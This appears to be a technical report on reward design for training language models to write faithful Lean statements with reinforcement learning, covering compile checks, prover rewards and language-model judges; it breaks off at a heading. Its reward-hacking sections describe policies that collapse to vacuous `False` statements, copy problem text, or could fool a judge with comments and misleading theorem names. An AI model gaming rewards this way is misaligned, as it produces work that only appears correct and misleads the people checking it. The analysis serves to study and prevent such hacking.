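# Reward design for training language models to write formal mathematical statements

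## Formal statements, the Lean checker and reinforcement learning

Autoformalisation is the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer program can check. The term also covers proofs, but this report deals only with statements. Most recent work targets Lean, a proof assistant (a program that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs), and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics. Since 2025 researchers have trained language models for this task with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lean can supply part of the score by checking whether a formal statement is well formed, but it cannot check whether the statement means the same as the original sentence. Reward design for autoformalisation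 is largely the search for a second signal that measures whether the meaning is preserved.

### A theorem in Lean

Consider the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, it reads:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by sorry
```

The word `theorem` opens a named statement, and the writer is free to choose the name, here `sum_of_evens`. `(a b : ℤ)` introduces two variables and gives their type, the integers. Every expression in Lean has a type. According to the *Introduction* to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, some expressions have types such as ℕ, the natural numbers, while mathematical statements such as `2 + 2 = 4` have the type `Prop`. Many of Lean's error messages concern types. If the theorem above ended in `a + b` instead of `Even (a + b)`, Lean would reject it because a number is not a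 statement.

`(ha : Even a)` and `(hb : Even b)` are hypotheses. Strictly, `ha` stands for a proof that *a* is even, which anyone applying the theorem has to supply. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares such a hypothesis to a precondition in a contract and explains that the h stands for "hypothesis". The conclusion follows the last free-standing colon. The proof normally follows `:=`, but here the placeholder `sorry` takes its place. Lean issues a warning for `sorry`, as the Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* page notes, but accepts the text. The placeholder uses an axiom that can prove anything, which is why the Lean manual rules it out of finished proofs.

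This placeholder makes possible a compile check, which tests whether Lean accepts a statement ending in `sorry` as well formed and well typed. Because `sorry` closes any goal, a false statement can pass this check. For instance, Lean still accepts the example without `(hb : Even b)`, though the theorem then falsely claims that an even integer plus any integer is even. Changing ℤ to ℕ gives a true but narrower theorem, which also compiles. Neither variant is faithful, because a faithful statement has the same meaning as the original, with no condition added, dropped or changed.

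### Proofs have a fixed target

A model that writes proofs is given the statement to prove, so Lean's check is enough to score the proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two proof-writing models of 7 billion parameters with a reward based only on this check. The reward was positive if Lean validated the full proof and negative otherwise.

The arrangement works even against a prover that tries to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a tool called comparator, which takes a trusted file of statements ending in `sorry` and checks that a submitted solution proves exactly those statements, using only permitted axioms. Anthropic applied such a check in 2026, when its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*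 reports that a comparator confirmed that the theorem at the end matches the statement already in Mathlib. A mathematician can read that statement at a glance, so nobody has to read the proof to know what it establishes.

When the model writes the statement, there is nothing to compare it with. Lean can show that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (Lean Language Reference). A small error can change the meaning, as in one model's version of a problem from the 1962 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The problem concerns a set *S* of rational numbers that is closed under addition and multiplication. For every rational *r*, exactly one of three things holds: *r* is in *S*, −*r* is in *S*, or *r* is zero. The task is to prove that *S* is the set of positive rationals. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang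 and Lyu, 2026) includes a version by one of the paper's trained models that has the closure conditions and the conclusion right, but writes the other condition as `r ∈ S ∨ -r ∈ S ∨ r = 0`. Because ∨ is an inclusive "or", this means "at least one" instead of "exactly one". The statement compiles but is false, since the set of all rationals meets every hypothesis and is not the set of positive rationals.

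Formal statements can also be wrong because Mathlib's definitions differ from the usual mathematical ones. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to formalise the claim that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses without containing the identity, which makes the formal statement false. One of three human reviewers gave this output a 10.

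The same researchers measured how often this happens on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, which could read Lean's error messages and try again, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected outputs and by majority confirmed 54 as mistranslations. Access to Lean's feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points on average but the accepted rate by only 27.2, so nearly half of the gain in compiling outputs came from translations the judges did not accept as faithful.

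Stronger models have narrowed the gap. Given a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced Lean that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements. GPT-5.2 accepted about 83% for each, and a follow-up review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to mistranslation. However, nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The reinforcement learning experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly used far smaller models, for which mistranslation remains common. They also used easier material than working mathematicians deal with. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) points out that almost everything known about language models and Lean comes from short, self-contained problems, whereas a statement in a research project has to fit the definitions around it.

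Faithfulness is also separate from truth. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives as its sample Lean statement an exercise from complex analysis: a function that is differentiable on an open set and has constant real part takes the same value at any two points of the set. This fails if the set consists of two separate discs, since the function can be 0 on one and *i* on the other. Textbook authors often leave the reader to infer the missing condition, that the set is connected. A translator must then either depart from the text by adding the condition or write a false statement. In the benchmark of 227 statements, 18 were false as written or had lost some context when they were taken from the book.

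### Demand for statements and the shortage of examples

Formal statements serve two purposes, which require different degrees of faithfulness. One is to give provers practice problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to find proofs by attempting problems in Lean, but people had formalised far too few problems by hand. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, therefore used a language model to turn about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. A mistranslation did little harm here because it was still a valid formal problem, and the prover could learn from trying to prove or disprove it.

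The other purpose is to check mathematics that people or models have written informally, and this check fails if the formal statement is unfaithful. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it rises by a constant step. An existing model's translation listed the constant step among the hypotheses. A prover can prove that version immediately, but the Lean-verified proof is not evidence about the original problem. In a second translation, the model summed the wrong range of terms, which made the statement unprovable, so a correct informal argument would look like a failure.

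There are few human-written examples of good translation because writing them takes expert time. The AlphaProof team started from about 2,500 problems that specialists had formalised, and ProofNet, a standard test set of undergraduate mathematics, has 371. Models produced the larger collections. *Lean Workbook* has 25,200 pairs of informal and formal statements, and another training set has 243,000. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes expert-annotated sets as small but reliable, and automatically formalised ones as large but unverifiable.

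Until 2025 the usual training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the Lean half of each pair. The results depend on the pairs, and Yu and colleagues object that the model gets no feedback on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to score answers. In June 2025 Yu and colleagues presented Mathesis as the first Lean autoformaliser trained with it. The same year Huang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general coding model, on only 859 problems, without any translations. On ProofNet, the rate at which the model passed both the compile check and a language model's check of meaning rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. The 859 problems included ProofNet's own, so this gain is better evidence that the model can learn from problems without answers than that it can handle new ones. On a separate set of textbook problems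 the rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. In April 2026 Su and colleagues described supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as standard practice.

### The training loop

Nearly all of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematical problems in ordinary language. The model being trained is called the policy. One round of training goes as follows.

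1. The policy receives a problem in ordinary language. If the problem asks for a value, the prompt has to include it, or the policy must solve the problem before it can state the theorem. Su and colleagues append the answer, so that a question about the infinite series of *k*²/2ᵏ ends with an instruction to show that the sum is 6.
2. The policy writes a group of candidate statements for that one problem. Su and colleagues sampled 8 per problem, and the *DeepSeekMath* team 64.
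3. A reward function scores each candidate. It normally runs the compile check and adds some signal about meaning, either from a language model or from a comparison with a statement known to be correct.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes the candidates that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

The number that drives the fourth step is the advantage. For a group of *G* candidates with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, candidate *i* has

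$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Only differences within the group count. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages as they were, and so does doubling every reward. A poor statement therefore gets reinforced if the others in its group scored worse.

If all candidates score the same, each candidate's numerator is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing from such a group, however many of its answers were wrong. To avoid such groups, Yu and colleagues had their starting model attempt each problem 14 times and dropped the problems on which all attempts earned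 the same reward. A reward function thus has to separate good candidates from bad ones among those the policy actually produces.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, adds two restraints:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

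Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to candidate *i*, divided by the probability it had under the version of the policy that generated the group. (*DeepSeekMath* computes this ratio for each token, or word fragment, and averages.) The ratio starts at 1 and changes as training takes further steps on the same group. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value in *Leanabell-Prover*, raising a good candidate's probability no longer improves the objective once the ratio passes 1.2, and lowering a bad candidate's probability no longer improves it once the ratio falls below 0.8. This limits how much one batch of scores changes the policy, but it does not bound the total change, because the ratios in the next round are relative to a newer version of the policy.

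The last term discourages the policy from moving too far in total from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The term is optional. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, whereas Huang and colleagues left the penalty out, on the grounds that training stayed stable without it and used less computation.

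### Reward hacking

The objective has no term for faithfulness, so training raises the probability of whatever scores well, even when it fails at the intended task. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, and the model need not intend it. One candidate that scores well for the wrong reason is enough to start it, because the update makes similar candidates more frequent in the next group.

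Huang and colleagues' reward normally requires a candidate to pass both Lean's compile check and a language model's check of meaning. When they removed either check, the policy learned to exploit the other. With only the compile check, it soon wrote the same kind of trivial statement for every problem. Their example is a theorem with a sensible name, `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, whose entire content is `False`. On ProofNet, this policy passed the compile check 100% of the time and the meaning check 0% of the time. With only the meaning check, the policy copied the problem's ordinary-language text into its answer; 74.66% of its outputs passed that check and 0.27% compiled. Their method omits the KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have slowed either collapse.

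The compile check worked correctly in the first of these runs, because `False` is a well-formed statement. A language model that judges meaning makes errors, so a policy trained on both checks can still collect the full reward by writing a statement that compiles and that the judge wrongly accepts as matching the original.

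## What Lean can reward: well-formed and provable statements

Lean can contribute to the reward by checking that a candidate statement is well formed and by verifying a proof of the statement if a prover finds one. Neither check uses the original problem, so a policy trained on either can raise its score with statements that mean something different from the problem.

### The compile check as a reward

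To compute this part of the reward, a program extracts the Lean code from the model's answer, places it in a file that imports Mathlib, and runs Lean on it. Yu and colleagues give 1 if Lean accepts everything up to `:= by sorry` and 0 otherwise. This score discards Lean's error messages, so a candidate with one misspelt name gets the same 0 as one that isn't Lean at all.

The check catches malformed text, type errors and names that do not exist in Mathlib. General models of 2024 and early 2025 often made these errors. On uproof, a collection of 5,273 textbook problems, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's Lean compiled 2.9% of the time on a single attempt, and DeepSeek-V3's 1.3%. Training on formal proofs does not necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues asked two models specialised in proving to write only statements, the output was often proof steps, malformed declarations or text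 from which no statement could be extracted.

The theorem about the sum of two even integers shows what the check misses. The table lists some ways to get it wrong.

| Change to the theorem | Compiles | Has a proof | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `Even a` becomes `EvenInteger a`, which Mathlib lacks | No | – | No |
| Hypothesis that *b* is even dropped | Yes | No, it is false | No |
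| ℤ becomes ℕ | Yes | Yes | No |
| `Even (a + b)` added as a hypothesis | Yes | Yes, in one step | No |
| `Odd a` added as a hypothesis | Yes | Yes, the hypotheses conflict | No |
| Conclusion becomes `True` | Yes | Yes, in one step | No |

The statements in the last two rows are vacuous, meaning they are true for trivial reasons. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so a theorem that assumes *a* is both even and odd holds whatever its conclusion is.

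Models do produce such statements, sometimes with several faults at once. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the problem asks for a proof that, when the function *x* − *a*eˣ has two zeros, the ratio of the larger to the smaller increases as *a* decreases. Lean accepts a version whose conclusion is `True` and whose hypotheses include the claim about the ratio, reversed so that the ratio increases with *a*. Another hypothesis gives the function a zero for every real *a*, which is impossible at *a* = 1 because eˣ is always greater than *x*.

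Other errors are harder to see. A theorem in the textbook benchmark of Zhang and colleagues states that an analytic function *g* on a domain has a logarithm if *g* is never zero and maps every loop in the domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version of the second condition requires only that for every loop in the domain, some shrinkable loop exists. A path that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition excludes nothing, and the theorem reduces to the false claim that every analytic function that is never zero on a domain has a logarithm.

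How much a policy can learn from the compile check also depends on how often it already passes, because GRPO needs groups with differing scores. If each of 8 candidates compiles independently with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance of a mixed group is about 99% at *p* = 0.5, but only 34% at *p* = 0.95 and 1.6% at *p* = 0.002. Problems differ in difficulty, which makes mixed groups rarer still. The lowest value matches DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, whose statements compiled 0.2% of the time on uproof. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned that model on 1,000 translation pairs because it produced too few correct statements for reinforcement learning to be efficient. Models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write Lean that compiles about 95% of the time on textbook statements, so the compile check would give no signal in most of their groups.

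### Training on one check alone

When Huang and colleagues trained with only the compile check, the model wrote `False` for every problem, and when they trained with only the meaning check, it copied the problem's prose. Neither run produced a ProofNet statement that passed both checks, while the untrained model had a 4.04% pass rate.

GRPO makes the collapse into `False` hard to reverse. A genuine attempt at an undergraduate problem usually fails to compile, while `False` always compiles, so groups that contain both reinforce `False`. Once every candidate in a group is `False`, the policy learns nothing from it. A genuine attempt would at best tie with the `False` candidates, and if it failed to compile, the update would make such attempts less likely.

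With both checks in place, 35.58% of the policy's ProofNet statements compiled and 26.15% passed both. But the sample output the researchers print from this run has serious faults. The problem is to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. One hypothesis in the Lean version is that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false, so the statement is vacuous. The hypothesis about the imaginary part is only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function.

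The same experiments show why the compile rate is a poor measure of progress. Huang and colleagues also trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on *Lean Workbook*. On ProofNet, 35.85% of that version's statements compiled, almost exactly the same share as for the version trained with reinforcement learning, but only 18.87% passed both checks. On uproof, the fine-tuned model's statements compiled more often than the other version's (20.4% against 18.6%) but passed both checks less often (7.5% against 9.6%). The judge was a small language model, so differences of a few points in the share passing both checks are uncertain.

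### How far compiling overstates faithfulness

Chen, Wu and colleagues measured the gap for a range of models in *ReForm* (October 2025). They compiled each statement, then asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whether those that compiled were faithful. The table gives the share of all problems whose statements compiled and the share whose statements both compiled and were judged faithful. PutnamBench contains 644 problems from the Putnam competition, and AIME 2025 has 30 from an American contest for secondary-school students. The average also covers ProofNet and miniF2F, a set of secondary-school competition problems. The first three models are specialised formalisers.

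| Model | AIME 2025: compiles / also faithful | PutnamBench: compiles / also faithful | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook | 70.0% / 3.3% | 62.1% / 9.3% | 68.9% / 19.5% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 80.0% / 16.7% | 69.7% / 25.1% | 73.9% / 33.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 66.7% / 26.7% | 74.2% / 41.4% | 77.3% / 50.1% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% / 13.3% | 61.6% / 45.8% | 48.8% / 42.4% |

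On AIME 2025, Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote 24 statements that compiled, of which the judge accepted 5. On PutnamBench, statements from Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook and GPT-5 compiled almost equally often, but GPT-5's were faithful about five times as often. A reward based on compiling alone would have scored the two models about the same. The specialised models were far more reliable at writing Lean that compiled than at preserving meaning. GPT-5's statements failed to compile more often on average, but those that compiled usually preserved the meaning.

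The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with expert labels on 82.9% of 859 test items. Its errors are unlikely to explain gaps of this size, because a second judge gave similar results (26.2% for Kimina-Autoformalizer on PutnamBench and 9.6% for Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook). Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly on their textbook statements. Kimina-Autoformalizer had a gap of 21.2 percentage points there, and a review by two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attributed 20.3 of those points to real mistranslations. Many errors from the seven single-attempt systems reviewed were obvious, such as tautologies, `True` as a conclusion, and contradictory hypotheses. Some statements put two unrelated algebraic structures on one type, so the same multiplication sign could refer to different operations.

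Automatic judging can also hide part of the gap. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reports that Herald, then regarded as the best formaliser, had a published accuracy of 97%, but a Lean expert who checked its output put it at 67%.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that pressure to compile widens the gap between the number of statements that compile and the number that judges accept. They gave a GPT-5.2 agent every combination of three tools, which were first drafts from Herald, search over Mathlib names and the web, and feedback from Lean, including its error messages. With no tools, the agent produced 54 compiling statements out of 227, and the judges accepted 45. With Lean's feedback alone, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The share of compiling statements that the judges accepted fell from 83%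 to 63%, and the number they rejected rose from 9 to 76.

Averaged over the other tools, nearly half of the gain in compiling statements came from outputs that the judges rejected. The researchers note that repairing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. For instance, an agent can remove an error by deleting the hypothesis that caused it. Most of the newly compiling statements in complex analysis were faithful, but far fewer were in algebra and topology.

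When the agent already had Lean's feedback, adding search lowered the compile rate by 5.1 points and the share of statements that compiled but were rejected by 8.1 points. Acceptance rose by 3.1 points, which is within the margin of error. This may be because an agent that can look up the right definition has less need to replace it with something that merely compiles.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning because it did not change GPT-5.2's parameters. But repeated repair and a compile reward both select for whatever Lean accepts. The experiment also supports keeping the check, because feedback alone nearly tripled the number of accepted statements. Many attempts had therefore failed for reasons the agent could fix without losing the meaning.

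### Provability as a second signal

Lean can also verify proofs. To use this in a reward, the trainer passes each candidate statement to a prover and gives credit if the prover finds a proof within a fixed budget. In the table above, this removes the variant with the dropped hypothesis, which is false. Many translation errors turn a true theorem into a false one, and the compile check cannot detect them. The other four unfaithful variants that compile would still earn the reward, two of them after a one-step proof.

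A prover may fail because the statement is false, because it is a faithful version of a hard problem, or because it is written in a form that the prover handles badly. In June 2025, Yu and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter provers on Gaokao-Formal, a set of 488 proof problems from China's university entrance examination with formal statements that experts had checked. With 32 attempts per problem, the provers proved between 10.0% and 15.2% of the statements. A reward for provability would therefore have given no credit to at least five out of six correct translations of these problems.

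A disproof is more informative, because if Lean verifies a proof of the statement's negation and the original theorem is true, the translation must be wrong. Hubert and colleagues used disproof in this way at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where some problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. A language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. When evaluating their translator, Hubert and colleagues also used quick attempts at proof and disproof to help choose between competing formalisations.

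### Training on a prover's successes

Mathesis is the main example of an autoformaliser trained on prover feedback. Yu and colleagues first train it using GRPO, with rewards for compiling and for preserving meaning. They then add a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs where one is preferred to the other.

1. The policy writes several candidate statements for each problem.
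2. Candidates that fail the compile check or a language model's check of meaning drop out.
3. A prover attempts the remaining statements.
4. Statements with a Lean-verified proof become preferred examples, and statements that the prover failed to prove become dispreferred ones.

For a problem *x* with preferred statement $y_w$ and dispreferred statement $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

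where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the proved statement, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the unproved one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. Yu and colleagues made a single pass over a fixed set of examples. Unlike in GRPO, the policy did not generate new statements during this stage, so it had no chance to discover an exploit and then build on it.

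The gains were moderate. LeanScorer, which uses a language model to check meaning, accepted at least one of six compiling statements for 71% of the Gaokao-Formal problems, up from 67%, and for 30% of the Putnam problems, up from 25%. The single-attempt rate on miniF2F rose from 69% to 79%. Averaged across provers, the second stage led to 13% more proofs on Gaokao-Formal and 2% more on miniF2F.

### The bias towards easy statements

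Rewarding provability favours statements that are easy to prove, and a circular or weakened statement is usually easier to prove than a faithful one. Suppose that 10% of the candidates that reach the prover are circular or weakened, and that the prover proves 90% of these but only 15% of the faithful ones. Then 9% of all candidates are proved but unfaithful, and 13.5% are proved and faithful. Unfaithful statements make up 40% of the preferred examples, four times their share among the candidates. The meaning check before the prover is the only protection against this, and selecting for provability increases the share of unfaithful statements that the check misses.

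This bias could explain one of Mathesis's results. Yu and colleagues compared how often four provers solved the expert-checked statements and Mathesis's translations, before and after the DPO stage.

| Prover | Gaokao-Formal: human / before DPO / after DPO | miniF2F: human / before DPO / after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.0% / 11.2% / 11.6% | 57.6% / 52.4% / 52.8% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill | 12.1% / 13.9% / 16.1% | 63.1% / 60.2% / 63.1% |
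| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 15.2% / 14.9% / 16.8% | 68.0% / 61.9% / 63.9% |
| Mathesis-Prover | 13.7% / 15.6% / 18.0% | 69.2% / 63.5% / 64.3% |

On Gaokao-Formal, all four provers solved more of the final Mathesis statements than of the human-written ones. The difference was largest for Mathesis-Prover, which solved 18.0% of the Mathesis statements and 13.7% of the human-written ones. Three of the provers also solved more of the statements Mathesis produced before its DPO stage than of the human-written ones, so prover feedback cannot fully explain the difference. On miniF2F, the provers solved at least as many of the human-written statements as of the Mathesis ones.

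Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the human versions spell out every premise, such as the domain of each function and sequence, and provers have had less practice with statements in that style. The second is that LeanScorer, whose approvals were correct 94% of the time in their test, let some unfaithful statements through. A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation could account for the whole difference of 4.3 percentage points, or about 21 problems. LeanScorer accepted a statement for about 71% of the 488 problems, or 346, and 6% of those is also about 21. This is an upper limit for a 6% error rate, because it assumes that every unfaithful statement was provable and that the human version of the same problem was not.

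The two explanations also overlap. If a relation holds for *n* ≥ 1 in the original problem but for every natural number, including 0, in the translation, the prover gets an extra assumption. This may make no difference, or it may make the theorem easier or even vacuous. In the 2026 version of the study, Yu and colleagues write that correctness is often hard to define directly, and that whether a function needs an explicit domain depends on whether omitting it affects the proof.

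The 2026 version also tests whether the DPO stage weakened the statements. Lean experts, who did not know which model had written what, reviewed translations of 50 problems from each benchmark, all of which had passed LeanScorer. They were told to mark weakened statements as wrong. They accepted 35 of the Gaokao-Formal statements from before the DPO stage and 39 from after it, compared with 45 and 46 on miniF2F. Weaker statements should have shorter proofs, but the average length of the proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found on Gaokao-Formal rose slightly, from 31.26 to 33.40 steps.

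In three examples, the prover went from no successes in 32 attempts on the earlier version of the statement to between 14 and 28 on the later one. Yu and colleagues judged both versions faithful in each case and attribute the difference to simpler encodings. For a problem about a factory's profit, the earlier version used an integral where algebra was enough. For a problem about the area of a triangle, the earlier version used Mathlib's general theory of volume, and the later one used a formula in coordinates. These examples show that provability can legitimately be used to choose between faithful statements, based on how easily a prover can work with them.

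The review is reassuring about this one short stage of training, but four more acceptances out of 50 could be chance. The proof lengths are weak evidence because the average excludes problems without a proof. If the DPO stage let the prover solve harder problems, their longer proofs would raise the average even if other statements had become easier. The experts also rejected 30% of the Gaokao-Formal statements from before the stage, although all the problems in the sample had passed LeanScorer. The error rate in the earlier test, which used another model's translations, was only 6%. If the candidates that reached the prover in training had an error rate near 30%, the risk of selecting unfaithful statements was larger than the 94% figure would imply.

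The provers also occasionally ended a proof with `apply?`, a command that searches Mathlib for a usable result, and Lean's check passed these proofs although they contained no real argument. Yu and colleagues excluded them, along with statements whose conclusion was `True`.

### Why a wrong translation can still train a prover

AlphaProof shows that the value of a wrong statement depends on which model is learning from it. Hubert and colleagues built their translator from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Specialists had formalised roughly 2,500 problems and written out the reasoning behind the translation for about 50 of them. Gemini used those 50 as examples to generate reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The translator then repeatedly attempted problems that had a known correct translation, and the team added an attempt to the training data only if AlphaProof could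 prove it equivalent to that translation. This expanded the set to about 70,000 examples.

Lean experts judged the finished system's single answer correct for only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems, with accuracy ranging from 81.3% in algebra to 33.3% in combinatorics. The 80 million statements it produced for training must therefore include many mistranslations.

They did little damage because each was still a valid problem for the prover. For each attempt, the system picked a statement and randomly assigned the prover to prove or disprove it. Lean checked the result, and both proofs and disproofs became training data.

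The system limited the time it spent on useless statements by choosing which problems to attempt. It did not return to a statement after disproving it, and it gave lower priority to statements that the prover kept failing to solve or had solved several times in a row. The latter would soon include circular and vacuous statements. Writing several versions of each problem also made it more likely that at least one was correct. Errors mainly wasted computation, and producing the statements already took a lot of it, about 100,000 days on Google's TPU chips, compared with about 80,000 for the main training of the prover.

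If the translator were rewarded for provability, it would earn full reward every time it produced an easily proved circular statement, even one that AlphaProof solved a few times and then set aside. Training would then make similar statements more common. Hubert and colleagues did not reward their translator this way. For the 2024 Olympiad, where a proof had to count as a solution to the original problem, they had experts write the formal statements by hand.

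## Judging meaning with a language model

Neither of Lean's checks uses the original problem, so the reward also needs a comparison between the problem and its translation. In most of these training experiments, this comparison is made by a semantic judge, a language model that decides whether a formal statement is faithful to the original text. A judge needs no human-written translation, so it can score an attempt at any problem. But it sometimes approves unfaithful statements or rejects faithful ones.

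### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest design is a general-purpose model with a prompt. Huang and colleagues trained their policy with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, in five steps.

1. A program extracts the Lean statement from the policy's answer and compiles it. A statement that fails gets a reward of 0.
2. The program removes comments and metadata from the statements that compile.
3. It puts the original problem and the Lean statement into a fixed prompt. The prompt tells the judge to analyse the two and decide whether they are equivalent, which requires "exactly the same conditions and conclusions". An empty or oddly formatted statement counts as false.
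4. The judge writes its analysis and ends with "true" or "false" in a box.
5. The program looks for the boxed verdict. "True" earns a reward of 1. "False" earns 0, and so does a response without a readable verdict.

The second step matters because Lean ignores comments. A policy could copy the original problem into a comment, next to a formal statement that means something else, and still pass the compile check. With the comment removed, the judge sees only the formal statement. That still includes the theorem's name, which the policy can choose to suggest a meaning the statement lacks. In the run that collapsed into `False`, the judge rejected every statement, however sensible its name.

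Treating unreadable responses as rejections is the cautious choice, because a technical failure may withhold a reward the policy earned but never grants an unearned one. The judge could write at most 2,048 tokens, so an analysis that hit the limit before reaching a verdict also counted as a rejection. The judge's temperature, a setting that controls randomness in word choice, was 0.6. The same statement could therefore pass on one reading and fail on another, which adds some noise to the reward.

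Yu and colleagues used a longer prompt with four criteria. The Lean version must represent the basic elements (variables, constants, operations, domains) correctly, express the same mathematical relationships, keep the structure and purpose of the problem, and include every condition and objective. The judge breaks the problem into components, matches them with the Lean code and explains its reasoning, then outputs "Appropriate" if the Lean version meets all four criteria and "Inappropriate" otherwise.

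### Recall, specificity and precision

Three measures describe how often a judge is right:

- **Recall** is the share of faithful statements that the judge accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of unfaithful statements that it rejects. The remaining unfaithful statements are false acceptances, so the false-acceptance rate is 100% minus the specificity.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted statements that are faithful.

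Huang and colleagues estimated recall and specificity for three models used as judges. For recall, they showed each judge the human-written translations in miniF2F and ProofNet. For specificity, they had a language model introduce errors into correct statements by adding, removing or altering conditions or conclusions.

| Judge | miniF2F: recall / specificity | ProofNet: recall / specificity |
|---|---|---|
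| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29% / 92.22% | 78.59% / 79.68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52% / 98.57% | 76.82% / 93.53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.22% / 97.95% | 72.51% / 90.84% |

All three models did worse on ProofNet's undergraduate mathematics than on secondary-school problems. The small Qwen model accepted about as many correct statements as the larger ones, but on ProofNet it missed three times as many planted errors as DeepSeek-V3 did.

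Precision depends on the mix of statements as well as on the judge. If a share π of the candidates is faithful, a judge with recall *r* and specificity *s* has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

Given DeepSeek-V3's ProofNet figures, 92% of its approvals are correct if half of the candidates are faithful, but only 57% are correct if one candidate in ten is faithful. The same judge's reward is therefore much less reliable when the policy is still weak or the problems are hard.

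A judge that reads more candidates is also more likely to approve at least one unfaithful statement. Huang and colleagues put the specificity of Qwen2.5-7B on ProofNet at 16.25% for eight attempts. This is 0.7968⁸, the chance that the judge rejects all eight unfaithful statements if its errors are independent. The same calculation gives 59% for DeepSeek-V3. The independence assumption is rough because real attempts at one problem often share a fault. For evaluation, the researchers kept errors from accumulating by sending the judge only the first compiling candidate for each problem. This protection is missing in training, where their groups had four candidates. Assuming independence again, DeepSeek-V3 has a 23% chance of approving at least one of four unfaithful statements. If it approved only one, the update would reinforce only that candidate.

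### Training a model to judge

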